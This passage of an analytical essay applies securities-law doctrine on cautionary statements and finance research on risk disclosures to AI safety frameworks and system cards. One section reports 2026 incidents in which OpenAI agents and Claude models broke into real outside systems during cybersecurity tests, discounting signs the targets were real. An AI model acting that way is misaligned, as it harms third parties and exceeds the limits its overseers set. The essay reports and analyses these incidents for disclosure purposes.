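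Even the Second Circuit expressed doubts in *Slayton v. American Express*. It pointed out that a judge must know what the important risks were before deciding whether a company warned of them, and that the natural way to find out is to ask which risks the company knew about. Rosen and Carey object that a judge could look at the risks a company objectively faced without asking what anyone knew. That is possible in principle, but the best evidence will often be the company's internal documents. The court left the question open and dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown actual knowledge.

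Brinker (2012), in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, sums up the majority's position as "if there is caution, there is never fraud" and rejects it. Brinker would keep the "or" but count warnings as meaningful only if they were substantive, specific to the company and tailored to the forecast, and reasonably revealed anything the company knew that made the forecast false. Under this rule, the carmaker would lose its protection unless it disclosed that its own estimate was far lower.

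The majority has the better argument about the text, and Horwich acknowledges there may be policy reasons to want a different rule. The best defense of the result is the one Becker gave in the Trump case. If the warnings are strong enough, no reasonable investor relies on the forecast, so it doesn't matter whether the company believed it. This defense works when the warnings cancel the forecast. The carmaker's warnings don't, because investors also learn from a forecast what management thinks is likely, and a list of possible problems doesn't correct a false impression about that. An honest carmaker and a dishonest one could publish the same forecast and warnings, so an investor who read them could not tell which company was honest.

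The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case against an executive who lies in a forecast, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

### How far the analogy reaches

A safety framework doesn't gain the statute's protection just by containing plans and warnings. A developer with no duty to report to the SEC can't use the safe harbor. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, does report, but it could invoke the rule over a sentence in Google DeepMind's framework only if investors sued under the federal securities laws. The rule would be no defense against a customer suing for breach of contract or a state enforcing its own AI law. Judges applying the rule have to ask whether a warning identifies the important things that could make this particular statement turn out wrong, and readers of AI documents can ask the same question.

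A warning can pass that test and still leave a reader poorly informed, because the statute sets only the minimum required for immunity. The Taj Mahal bondholders complained that the prospectus never mentioned that the casino had to win about $1.3 million from gamblers every day to pay its debts. The Trump court called that figure superfluous, since investors already knew that so large a casino would need to win a great deal. The figure may have been superfluous for deciding whether the prospectus was fraudulent, but an investor could have compared it with what other Atlantic City casinos were winning to judge the odds of repayment, and would have learned more from it than from pages about intense competition. Similarly, a system card can warn in detail about misuse and still leave readers poorly informed if it omits the score that would show how close the model came to a threshold.

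Forecasts and promises also differ in who controls the outcome, though the statute treats a sales projection and a statement of management's plans alike. A carmaker can make an honest sales forecast and still be wrong, because sales depend on customers, suppliers and competitors. Whether an AI company pauses training depends mostly on the company. Its executives know whether they mean to keep the promise when they write it, and they later decide whether to keep it. A warning that "circumstances may change" is therefore less informative about a promise than about a forecast, because the circumstance most likely to change is the company's own willingness to follow through. An informative warning would name the conditions under which the company would continue training, such as a rival's release of a comparable model. Anthropic comes close when it explains that it won't promise to pause alone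 while its competitors continue.

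## When have courts found a warning meaningful?

Congress said little about what makes a warning "meaningful", so judges have worked it out in disputes over particular forecasts. They have refused early protection to a company that warned about its own products by name, and have protected one that never mentioned the accounting charge behind most of its loss. Judges made these rulings at the start of a case, when they assume the shareholders' allegations are true and decide only whether the suit can continue. The rulings help explain what a warning must contain, but they don't establish that any of the companies committed fraud.

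### Baxter's fixed list

In November 2001 Baxter International, which makes medical products, publicly forecast that in 2002 its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens", its earnings per share would grow in the "mid teens", and its operations would generate at least $500 million in cash. Baxter repeated these figures for months and often called them "our 2002 full-year commitments". On July 18, 2002, it reported disappointing second-quarter sales and profits, and its shares fell from $43 to $32.

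The shareholders who sued Baxter said it had kept six problems from them. Its kidney-care division had missed its internal budgets for years. Baxter had closed plants in Sweden and Florida that had been its main source of low-cost dialysis products. In March 2002 a sterility failure had forced it to destroy several batches of a major product, at a cost of more than $10 million. The other three problems were weak sales in Latin America, a glut of one blood-plasma product and poor sales of another.

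Baxter's defense relied on a passage in its annual report warning that interest rates, economic conditions, competitors' prices, manufacturing capacity, new plant start-ups, patents, regulators and the results of product testing could affect its performance. Baxter had also named three series of its dialyzers, the filters that clean a patient's blood, as a possible source of legal or regulatory trouble. The trial court thought this specific enough and dismissed the suit, but the Seventh Circuit revived it.

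Judge Easterbrook (2004) wrote in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* that the requirement of meaningful cautionary statements "is not itself meaningful". A company that had warned of everything important would have misled nobody and would not need a safe harbor. It would need one only if its warnings left something out, and shareholders could then always argue that the omission made the warnings inadequate. On that reading, the safe harbor would never protect anyone. Easterbrook blamed a compromise between legislators who wanted no safe harbor and others who wanted one without required warnings, but he accepted that judges had to give the words some meaning.

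Easterbrook held that a company has to point to the principal risks as they stood when it made the forecast. Investors learn nothing from a warning that "all businesses are risky". Baxter's warning was more specific, but naming a few products could not be enough by itself. Otherwise any company could list its lines of business, add that it might have problems in any of them, and escape liability "even if a precipice was in sight". Easterbrook could not tell whether Baxter had listed the principal risks, since these might have been the ones the shareholders named. Baxter could still win if its internal documents later showed that its list was the right one.

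Baxter also hurt its case by leaving both its forecasts and its list of warnings unchanged after the plants closed and the sterility failure destroyed stock. Easterbrook thought this raised the possibility that the company had made its forecasts sound more certain than its own estimates justified.

Easterbrook excused Baxter's executives for not giving analysts the full directions to the written warnings that the statute requires for spoken forecasts. He did so because the shareholders didn't claim to have heard the forecasts, only that the forecasts had raised the market price they paid. He reasoned that if professional traders had factored the forecasts into the price, they had factored in the published warnings too. AI safety documents have no equivalent of that price, so someone who reads only the announcement of a new model misses the caveats in its system card, however many experts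 have read them.

### Why the law doesn't ask for numbers

Easterbrook also described a far more useful warning Baxter could have given. After forecasting growth in the low teens, it could have added that the result might be five percentage points higher or lower, a range of about 8% to 18%. It could also have stated the probability that growth would fall below 10%. Easterbrook wrote that Baxter "surely had developed internally some estimate of likely variance", and he thought publishing it would have done much to soften the shock of July 2002.

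He nevertheless held that the law required none of this. Congress asked companies to identify important factors, not to attach a probability to each. Some uncertainties are also hard to put into numbers, such as whether Congress would extend Medicare to prescription drugs or whether regulators would approve a rival's product. Detail can also hurt shareholders. If Baxter had explained how its sterility failure happened and how it restored production, competitors could have learned from its mistake for free and then undercut its prices. He also feared that companies would "shut up" if the law demanded too much.

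These are reasons not to make numbers a condition of immunity, but they are weaker reasons for a reader to accept a warning without numbers. An AI company has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a test score and its margin of error seldom would. The chance of a one-off event can also be estimated. Sherman Kent's intelligence analysts routinely had to judge the chance of an invasion, and a company that decides to release a model has in effect judged that the chance of disaster is low enough.

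### What American Express already knew

In early 2001 American Express owned a large portfolio of high-yield debt, including junk bonds and collateralized debt obligations (securities that pool many bonds or loans). On May 15 it reported that the portfolio had lost $182 million in the first quarter and said it expected total losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". Two months later it announced a further loss of $826 million, more than four times the first-quarter loss.

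A few pages after the forecast, American Express warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. According to a column on *Slayton v. American Express* by the law firm Paul Weiss (2010), the shareholders said the company knew something more specific, that defaults were rising on the bonds inside its supposedly safer, investment-grade debt obligations. They alleged that executives had been discussing possible further losses since early May, before the forecast came out.

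The Second Circuit found American Express's warning vague and close to boilerplate. The judges wrote that the company had, in effect, warned that "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio". An investor who had read the forecast already knew that it would be wrong if the portfolio got worse. The company had also used the same language in several filings before it received the new information, so it could hardly have written the warning for this forecast.

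American Express still won, because the statute also protects a company if plaintiffs cannot show that it actually knew its statement was false. The judges accepted that management had been told to expect further deterioration but did not know how large it would be, and so arguably had no basis for saying "substantially lower". But the shareholders had no facts to show that anyone at the company believed the losses would exceed $182 million, and they had suggested no motive for deceiving investors. The court called it a close case. Because the company did not win on the strength of its warning, the judges' criticism of the warning is a better guide to its value than the outcome.

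### Harman's unsold stock

Harman International made audio equipment and car electronics, including portable navigation devices. On April 26, 2007, it announced that two private equity investors might buy the company. On a call with analysts the same day, its chief executive, Sidney Harman, discussed a plan to sell 618,000 navigation devices in the financial year ending in June. The company had sold 300,000 in the first nine months, including 84,000 in the latest quarter, so it needed to sell 318,000 in the final three. An analyst asked whether he still expected to pass 600,000. "We do, and we said so," he replied. The shares rose from about $103 to $122.

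According to the shareholders, a design change early in 2007 had made much of the unsold stock obsolete. In June the company agreed to sell 100,000 of the older devices for $110 less than the usual $350 each. It missed its target for the year by more than 200,000 units. On a second call, in September, the chief financial officer nonetheless spoke of continued "growth and expansion" in the navigation business. The following January the company cut its profit forecast, citing navigation devices as the main reason, and its shares fell by nearly 40% in a day.

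The company argued that it had warned of obsolescence many times. It had said in its annual report that sales could suffer if it failed to develop new products and that competitors might introduce better designs. On the April call, Harman had said that stocks of the devices had grown and that the European market was extremely competitive. The trial court thought this was enough, partly because investors could compare 300,000 with 618,000 and judge the target for themselves.

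The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Judge Rogers pointed out in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2015) that a warehouse full of devices might hold the latest models or ones that nobody wanted, and investors could not tell which from the company's remarks. The sales figures did not protect the forecast either, because the chief executive had told a doubting analyst that the target was still within reach. Rogers held that a warning is not meaningful if facts already established when the company gives it make it misleading. By September the company knew much more about its problem, but it gave essentially the same warnings as in April, and its annual reports for 2006 and 2007 were nearly indistinguishable.

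### When praise counts as a fact

The Harman shareholders also challenged a sentence in the 2007 annual report that described sales of navigation devices as "very strong during fiscal 2007". The trial court had dismissed it as vague puffery because "strong" is subjective. Rogers reversed that ruling too. The company had tied the claim to one product and one year. The devices belonged to a division that made up about 70% of its business, and executives had spent months answering questions about them. A reasonable investor could therefore take "very strong" as a report of what had happened. Rogers contrasted the sentence with another company's boast that it sold "the best tires in the world", which nobody could check.

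Courts have been more forgiving of other companies. In August and November 2022 the chief financial officer of Funko, which makes vinyl figures, called its inventory "generally high quality", and in August she also said it was in a "really good healthy position". One warehouse supervisor estimated that 30% of the stock arriving at a new Arizona warehouse was unsellable, and the company later wrote off tens of millions of dollars of inventory. In *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, Judge Mendoza (2026) treated the remarks as puffery, reasoning that investors know how to discount executives' optimism. The Second Circuit took the same view in *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2025), where the exercise-bike maker had described its inventories as "healthy", though the court also thought the word meant only that Peloton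 had enough bikes for the holiday season.

Funko is hard to reconcile with Harman. The amount of inventory a company can't sell is a matter of fact, like its sales for the year, and an investor had asked Funko directly whether it would have to take any action on its inventory. A court that followed Rogers might well have let that claim proceed. Her approach is also more useful for AI documents. "Our safeguards are robust" is close to the boast about tires. "Our safeguards performed very well in this model's biological misuse tests" is still imprecise, but it refers to particular tests whose results could prove it wrong.

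### Ivax and the missing writedown

Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, fared much better in court with its warnings. On September 30, 1996, the last day of the third quarter, it forecast a loss of $43 million for that quarter. In November it announced a loss of $179 million. Of this, $104 million was a writedown of goodwill, the part of the price paid for a business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Ivax had not mentioned a possible writedown in its September press release or in a more hopeful one in August.

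In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), Judge Cox held for the Eleventh Circuit that Ivax's warnings were sufficient. He considered them the opposite of boilerplate because Ivax had written them for the statements they accompanied. In August, Ivax said it hoped its banks would waive a default on a loan, and warned that the decision was up to the banks. In September, it announced plant closures, and warned that their timing depended on buying a factory in Canada and leasing a building in Kentucky. Cox held that a company need not list every risk if it warns of "risks of a significance similar to that actually realized", because an investor then knows enough to decide how much danger to accept.

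That test seems right, but Cox applied it generously. None of the risks Ivax listed was obviously comparable to a $104 million charge. Its chairman had given a rough range, saying the loss might differ from the forecast by "as much as several million dollars". Even without the charge, the loss would have been $75 million, $32 million more than Ivax forecast. A range without a good basis can mislead investors more than giving no range at all.

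The shareholders wanted to add evidence that Ivax knew in September that it would need the writedown. Judge Cox refused because the Eleventh Circuit reads the law to make a company's knowledge irrelevant once its warnings are adequate. The SEC then supported part of the shareholders' request for a rehearing. It objected to the implication that a warning could be meaningful even if the company knowingly left out a fact far more important than anything it listed. The judges replied in a two-page order, *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), that they had not considered this argument because nobody had made it in time.

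The ruling also matters for documents that mix facts with expectations. Ivax had explained its forecast with a list of factors. Some were known, such as the bankruptcy of a customer that owed it $16 million, and others were expected, such as higher returns of unsold drugs. Cox treated the whole list as forward-looking because he feared that companies would otherwise leave the facts out. He conceded that this approach might "open a loophole for misleading omissions".

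Easterbrook later cited Ivax for the rule that a company need not predict what actually goes wrong, but he would probably have handled the case differently. Under his approach, the shareholders could have asked for documents showing whether the writedown was already one of the main risks on September 30.

### Four criteria for a meaningful warning

The courts' reasons suggest four criteria. A meaningful warning addresses the particular forecast, names the principal risks at the time, changes when those risks change, and is consistent with what the company knows. American Express's warning failed to address its particular forecast because it would have suited any forecast about any bond portfolio. Whether Baxter had named the principal risks was an open question. Baxter, American Express and Harman all had trouble updating their warnings as risks changed. Harman's silence about its obsolete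 stock is the clearest case of a warning that was inconsistent with what the company knew.

A warning can meet all four criteria and still not mention what later goes wrong. If a carmaker warns that its sales forecast depends on one battery supplier, and an earthquake then destroys the carmaker's own factory, the warning was still good. Likewise, an AI company's warning that its tests may understate a model's hacking ability is still good if the model later causes harm in a way nobody had reason to expect. Readers should judge a warning by what the company could have known when it wrote it.

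Outsiders can check two of the criteria from the documents alone: whether a caveat would fit another model equally well, and whether it changed after new test results. A similar comparison over time decided part of the Peloton case. The company used the same sentence about the danger of excess inventory in May, August and November 2021. The Second Circuit accepted it in the May filing but found it plausibly misleading in the two later ones, because by then Peloton had cut the price of its bike by $400, allegedly to clear unsold stock. One of the three judges dissented. He thought the sentence could not have misled investors who had seen Peloton's inventory figures and, in November, its $1 billion cut to its forecast.

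The other two criteria depend on what the company knows, which outsiders usually learn only from leaks, whistleblowers or lawsuits. A company can also meet them because it doesn't know about a problem. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against the solar company SunPower, which had warned in general terms that components might fail, although some of its connectors were already cracking. According to Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026), the warning was not misleading because the shareholders could not plausibly allege that anyone at SunPower knew about the cracks. This is fair to a company that was honestly unaware, but an AI company that tests its models less will also know less, and so will find it easier to keep its warnings consistent with what it knows.

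### Does a demanding test silence companies?

A drawback of Easterbrook's approach is that it makes suits hard to dismiss before discovery, the expensive stage in which the shareholders' lawyers obtain the company's internal documents. Without those documents, he could not tell whether Baxter had named its main risks, so the case had to go on. Shareholders can nearly always say that the main risk was the one that happened. If that were enough, most suits over missed forecasts would reach discovery, and a cautious company would stop making forecasts. Congress had tried to prevent this, and the negotiators wrote that the safe harbor should not become an occasion to "conduct discovery on what factors were known to the issuer".

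Lyle Roberts, a securities litigator, raised a similar worry about the Ninth Circuit's Funko ruling in a commentary republished by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The court had treated some of Funko's risk warnings as implicit claims about the present, which the safe harbor doesn't cover. Roberts objected that almost every suit over a forecast alleges that the company left out some present fact, so this exception could leave the safe harbor with almost nothing to protect. That has not happened so far. In the same ruling, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the judges applied the safe harbor to Funko's statements about its future distribution capabilities.

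Other cases since Asher also suggest that discovery is not automatic. American Express avoided it even though the court did not find its warning meaningful. In 2023 a trial judge dismissed claims over eight of Peloton's forecasts because the company had accompanied them with extensive and meaningful warnings. But these cases come from other circuits, where Asher is influential but not binding, and a few rulings can't show how often suits reach discovery.

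There is even less evidence about whether companies stopped making forecasts after Asher in 2004. Some continued. Harman gave its target of 618,000 devices in 2007, and Peloton forecast annual revenue of $5.4 billion in 2021. But a company that makes no forecast can't be sued over one, so court records don't show how many stopped. One study found a modest increase in forecasting after the 1995 Act, but it appeared six years before Asher and so can't show that ruling's effect.

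Baxter could have provided much of what Easterbrook wanted by revising one paragraph when it closed its plants, without publishing its costs or its sales strategy. Large AI developers are also less free to say nothing than Baxter was, because California requires them to publish a safety framework. If courts held these developers to a stricter standard, they would be more likely to make vaguer promises than to make none.

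## Is it misleading to say a harm could happen when it already has?

A warning that a harm could happen can be misleading if the company knew about the harm and readers would assume nothing had happened yet. Harman, for example, warned of obsolescence when much of its inventory was allegedly already obsolete. Since 2021 the Ninth Circuit has let shareholders sue Google's parent company and Facebook over warnings of this kind. Other courts have been more reluctant. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in 2024 but dismissed the case without answering it.

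### How a true warning can mislead

The law of fraud covers half-truths, which are true statements that leave out something the listener needs to know. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in the Facebook case, gives everyday examples. Suppose a realtor tells a buyer that a rise in crime could reduce a house's value, when burglars have just hit several homes in the neighborhood. The statement is true, but the buyer will probably conclude that crime hasn't risen, since a candid realtor would have mentioned the burglaries. Someone who says "I could lose my job if I'm ever arrested" misleads in the same way if they were arrested last week.

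Not every "could" has this effect. If an organizer says rain could cancel next month's outdoor concert, nobody infers that yesterday was dry, and yesterday's weather doesn't affect the concert. The government lawyers therefore proposed asking whether a reasonable investor would take the warning to mean the event had not occurred, and whether learning that it had would matter to the investor's view of the company.

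American companies have no general duty to tell investors everything important. They may stay silent about many past events, but if they discuss a risk, they may not give a false impression of it. Public companies must discuss risks, because the SEC requires their annual reports to include a "risk factors" section covering the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky.

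### What Google knew in April 2018

In March 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+. For three years, outside developers had been able to collect email addresses, birth dates and other details that users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant access logs. It could estimate that the bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not tell how many developers had misused it.

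News had just broken that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. According to the shareholders, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the bug would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and that it "almost guarantees" that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Pichai allegedly approved a plan to keep quiet.

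Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its most recent annual report that concerns about its privacy practices, "even if unfounded, could damage our reputation". In its quarterly report on April 23, it told investors that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors, and it repeated this in July. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug and the memo in October, and Alphabet's shares fell for three days in a row.

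Judge Ikuta wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that a warning of what "could" or "may" occur is misleading when the company knows that it has occurred. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the Google+ bug before filing either report. Ikuta rejected this argument because the patch did not undo three years of exposure, and because a memo had described further weaknesses serious enough that Google allegedly decided to close the consumer version of Google+.

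The ruling had limits. The court let the misstatement claims over the two quarterly reports proceed but rejected those over ten other statements. It also distinguished an earlier case that Tesla had won, in which Tesla had acknowledged that it was already facing the kind of challenges it warned about. Alphabet had not only left an old warning in place but also told investors that nothing important had changed.

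### What Facebook knew in February 2017

Facebook's employees noticed in September 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was receiving large amounts of user data. The data came from a personality quiz by an academic, Aleksandr Kogan. About 250,000 people took the quiz, but Kogan also collected data about their friends, more than thirty million people in all. When *The Guardian* reported on the data that December, Facebook said publicly that it was investigating, but one of its executives privately told Cambridge Analytica that the firm had broken Facebook's rules. In June 2016 Facebook learned from Kogan that the firm had received more data than it had admitted, and the firm's chief executive then refused to certify that all of it was gone.

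In February 2017 Facebook warned in its annual report that any failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data", which in turn "could harm our business and reputation". Cambridge Analytica had already misused Facebook users' data by then. The full story came out in March 2018, and within a week Facebook's shares had lost nearly 18% of their value, or more than $100 billion.

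In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), Judge McKeown followed the Alphabet ruling. She faulted Facebook for presenting the risk as "purely hypothetical when that exact risk had already transpired". It did not matter that Facebook did not yet know how badly its reputation would suffer. Facebook had also told investors that hacking and phishing "have occurred on our systems in the past", but this did not help its defense because Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by other means.

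Judge Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warnings as predictions of harm to Facebook's business, and the shareholders had not alleged that Facebook knew of any such harm in February 2017. Much of the story was also in the newspapers by then. He thought Google's case was different because its staff had predicted the damage in writing, and Alphabet then told investors nothing had changed.

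Bumatay's reading fits the sentence about business and reputation well enough. It is harder to accept for Facebook's statement that if developers were careless, users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". He took that too as a warning about the lawsuits and fines that could follow, but an ordinary reader would take it as a warning about the data.

As with Baxter and Harman, neither ruling established that the company had committed fraud. But Facebook had already paid $100 million in 2019 to settle a case in which the SEC made the same argument about the company's warnings.

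### Do the appeals courts really disagree?

Facebook asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, arguing that the appeals courts had split three ways. The Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) summarizes the positions Facebook attributed to them. To compare these positions, suppose a carmaker warns that battery fires could hurt its sales when one of its batteries has already caught fire.

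According to Facebook, the Sixth Circuit would let the carmaker leave the fire out. The First, Second, Third, Fifth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits would require the carmaker to mention the fire only if it knew the fire would harm its business. The Ninth Circuit alone would require the carmaker to mention the fire even if it knew of no threat to its business.

The investors denied that there was any split. In Amalgamated Bank's *Brief in Opposition*, they argued that the Ninth Circuit had never required companies to disclose harmless events. Facebook argued that there was no harm because the public already knew about Cambridge Analytica and didn't care. The court had considered this argument and found that the public did not yet know the extent of the misconduct.

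The investors also argued that companies had won in other circuits because the harms they had warned about had not happened. For example, Keryx Biopharmaceuticals had warned of a supply interruption, but the shareholders' facts did not show one. Globus Medical had warned of lower sales, but the shareholders showed only that it had lost one distributor. The Sixth Circuit case concerned Yum! Brands, a fast-food company that warned about food safety after eight batches of its chicken in China had tested positive for drug residues. The judges called this "hardly a companywide food safety epidemic" and said that a risk warning might support liability in other circumstances. Their decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

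The US government sided with the investors. Its lawyers pointed out that a typical risk factor covers both an event and its consequence, and that a company can mislead readers about the event before the consequence occurs. The realtor's remark, for example, would be misleading even if house prices had not yet fallen. Some courts require a company to disclose an event only if it is almost certain to harm the business. The government's lawyers rejected that test because investors also care about harms that are merely likely. They agreed with the investors that a company can leave out an event with no implications for its future.

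Facebook probably overstated how much the courts disagree, but they do read these warnings differently. If a court treats a warning as misleading only when harm to the business is nearly certain, a company can protect itself by writing that a breach "could harm our results" without disclosing a breach it knows of. It can then argue that its results have not suffered yet.

The justices heard the case on November 6, 2024. Sixteen days later the Supreme Court dismissed it in one sentence, without giving reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which had supported Facebook, reported that several justices had suggested at the hearing that Facebook only wanted them to correct a ruling on its particular facts, and had asked whether Facebook had changed its argument. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in California and the other western states the circuit covers. The Supreme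 Court issued no securities opinions in 2025, according to *3 Securities Litigation Trends To Watch In 2026* (Cosenza, Cording and Ekono, 2026).

### What the courts have decided since

In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the toymaker Funko, in an opinion it amended that September. Funko had warned that it might be unable to manage its inventory when, according to the shareholders, it had already failed to do so. According to Davis Polk's summary of the February opinion, the shareholders could sue over some of these warnings because the risks had already materialized.

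However, shareholders must show that the company knew about the problem, which is why SunPower won in the same court five months later. Alston & Bird (2026) noted that shareholders can't avoid this requirement by describing the problem as an omission.

The Second Circuit seems more forgiving. In May 2026 it ruled for the clothing retailer Gap, whose shareholders complained that it had repeated generic warnings without mentioning that the risk had already materialized. According to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company's Risk Disclosures* (2026), this is not fraud unless the company told investors that the risk was only hypothetical. The court said its earlier decisions involved different facts. But the previous year it had allowed a claim over Peloton's repeated warning about excess inventory, so it is hard to predict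 when the court will read "could" as a denial that the harm has happened.

### The case for letting companies say "could"

The best argument against liability is that investors know companies use the risk factors section to describe what might go wrong and other sections to report what already has. If every company writes "could" whether or not the event has happened, the word has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an experienced reader infers nothing from it and can't be misled by it.

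This may be true of some investors, but it is a guess about how people read. The government lawyers pointed out that the Sixth Circuit had given no reasoning for it, and the investors said that Facebook had offered no support for it either. A company that relies on this argument also concedes that its warning was boilerplate, at least about whether the harm had already occurred.

Critics of the Ninth Circuit also worry that disclosures will become too long. Large companies deal with misuse, faults and attempted break-ins all the time, and the Washington Legal Foundation fears that they will pad their risk factors with past incidents to be safe, leaving investors to search for the few that matter. The Supreme Court once warned against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The government's lawyers thought this fear exaggerated, because courts had allowed such suits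 for years without the predicted padding and companies are liable only for omitting something material.

The government has the stronger argument in that exchange, but companies can add "has happened in the past" to each warning, which is easier than listing every incident. Nearly every large technology company could truthfully have written Facebook's remark about hacking and phishing, for example, and investors could not have learned from it whether the attacks were minor or had exposed millions of people. Companies that respond to the Alphabet ruling this way will replace one kind of boilerplate with another. A useful disclosure has to identify the event and give some idea of its size.

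### When AI models broke into real systems

In 2026, some AI companies had to describe a harm that had already happened. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR published an independent investigation in August, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems, also during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

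A developer can honestly write that its models "could" attack real systems during a test until it learns that they have. After that, the sentence is a half-truth. The dispute about business harm hardly matters here, because people read a system card or risk report to learn what the model might do to others, and a break-in harms others whatever it does to the developer's revenue.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the break-ins as events that happened, not as harms that could happen. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Those cases do not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported, so a full count requires both accounts. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging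 Face break-in but called it a "warning shot", which is a strange description of an actual break-in because a warning shot is meant to miss.

Both companies disclosed much sooner than Google, which kept its bug quiet for about six months, or Facebook, which took more than two years. They may have had less choice about disclosing, because the owner of a system can discover a break-in and report it, whereas few Google+ users could have known that a developer had copied their birth dates.

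A caveat about a possible harm can still be honest after a related incident. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. One successful break-in would not necessarily show that a model had reached the Critical threshold, so OpenAI could still have been unsure whether Astra had.

It also matters whether a document was written before or after the company discovered the harm. Until someone noticed Anthropic's misconfiguration, its staff had reason to believe that the models were attacking a simulation. A system card from that period that treated real break-ins as only a possibility would have been wrong but honest, much like SunPower's warning about its components. An incident report is therefore more useful if it gives the dates of both the event and its discovery. But a company that keeps only two weeks of logs,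 as Google did, may never learn how much harm it has to report.

Saying "could" can still mislead after a developer has corrected the network settings. Alphabet argued that it had already fixed its bug, and Ikuta's answer to that argument applies here. The settings explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on despite signs that their targets were real, and a later model might do the same. A more informative caveat would state that earlier models entered real systems four times during tests, that the company has fixed the connection, and how often the new model stops when it sees evidence that a target is real.

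## What has finance research found about boilerplate and specific risk warnings?

Judges have to guess how investors read a warning, but finance researchers can roughly measure it by comparing thousands of company filings with share prices and later events. They have found that investors learn something from the average company's risk warnings, and that specific or newly changed warnings are more informative than generic or repeated ones. Most of the effects are small, however, and some weakened after the 2008 financial crisis.

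Much of this research became possible in December 2005, when the SEC began to require most public companies to list their risk factors in every annual report. Until then, companies had to list them only when they offered new securities.

### Do riskier companies warn more?

Critics expected the new risk factor section to be useless, because a company doesn't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes a securities lawyer's summary of what such sections really tell investors, which ends, "We can promise you nothing else." It also gives the example of the gunmaker Remington Arms, which warned in 2009 that "weather and other Acts of God" could destroy its stock.

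The researchers analyzed 9,076 annual reports for the financial years 2005 to 2008. The risk factors section averaged 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. Their software searched each section for more than 300 risk-related terms and sorted them by type of risk, such as financial, legal or tax.

Companies with more debt, more volatile shares or lower profits used more of these terms. Heavily indebted companies also gave more of the section to financial risks, and those with low tax rates gave more to tax risks. These patterns would not exist if every company had copied the same list. But investors could already see a company's debts in its accounts, so they might have learned nothing new even from a warning that fit the company.

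Campbell and colleagues therefore compared companies that had looked equally risky before their reports came out. They estimated that a company with 396 risk terms in its report (the 75th percentile) would have shares about 1.9% more volatile over the next year than a company with 151 (the 25th percentile). For an average share, that would raise the typical daily movement from 3.1% to just under 3.2%. The shares would also be 2.5% more sensitive to movements in the whole market.

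The differences are small, and later bad news could have caused them even if nobody read the warnings. But companies with unexpectedly many warnings also had worse returns in the three days around the filing, which suggests that some investors were reading them. Campbell and colleagues describe a similar result by Kravet and Muslu, who counted the sentences in annual reports that contained any of 20 risk-related words and linked year-to-year changes in that count to the volatility of the company's shares.

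A warning can make a company look riskier and still leave investors less uncertain. Dealers set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that other traders know more than they do. After allowing for how risky each company looked, Campbell and colleagues found that this gap was 2.7% narrower for the companies with more warnings. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that when companies changed more of their individual risk factors, investors paid a smaller premium to insure against unexpected swings in the share price. *Revealing the risk perception of investors using machine learning* (2024) studied American property trusts from 2005 to 2019 and found that most kinds of disclosed risk went with lower volatility, the opposite of what Campbell and colleagues found for volatility.

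Property trusts may be different, since investors can learn a lot about a building from public sources. A specific warning can also raise perceived risk and reduce uncertainty at the same time. An investor who learns that a carmaker's battery contract ends in June may think the company is riskier, but no longer has to wonder when the contract ends. Likewise, an AI company's admission that a model passed a test of dangerous capabilities can raise a reader's estimate of the danger while making that estimate less uncertain.

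### Did the warnings become less informative after 2008?

Campbell's data end with the financial crisis. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, compared 2006 to 2008 with 2009 to 2014. They confirmed the earlier findings for the first period, but in the second, the share, bond and option markets all reacted much less to unexpected risk factors.

The decline came mainly from weaker reactions to new warnings, so increased repetition does not explain most of it, perhaps because investors had never paid much attention to repeated warnings. The researchers also found that the link between a company's warnings and its later risk of bankruptcy, which they estimated from its accounts, had weakened. This result is more worrying. Weaker market reactions alone might only mean that investors had stopped reading the warnings, but a weaker link to bankruptcy risk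 suggests that even a careful reader would have learned less from them.

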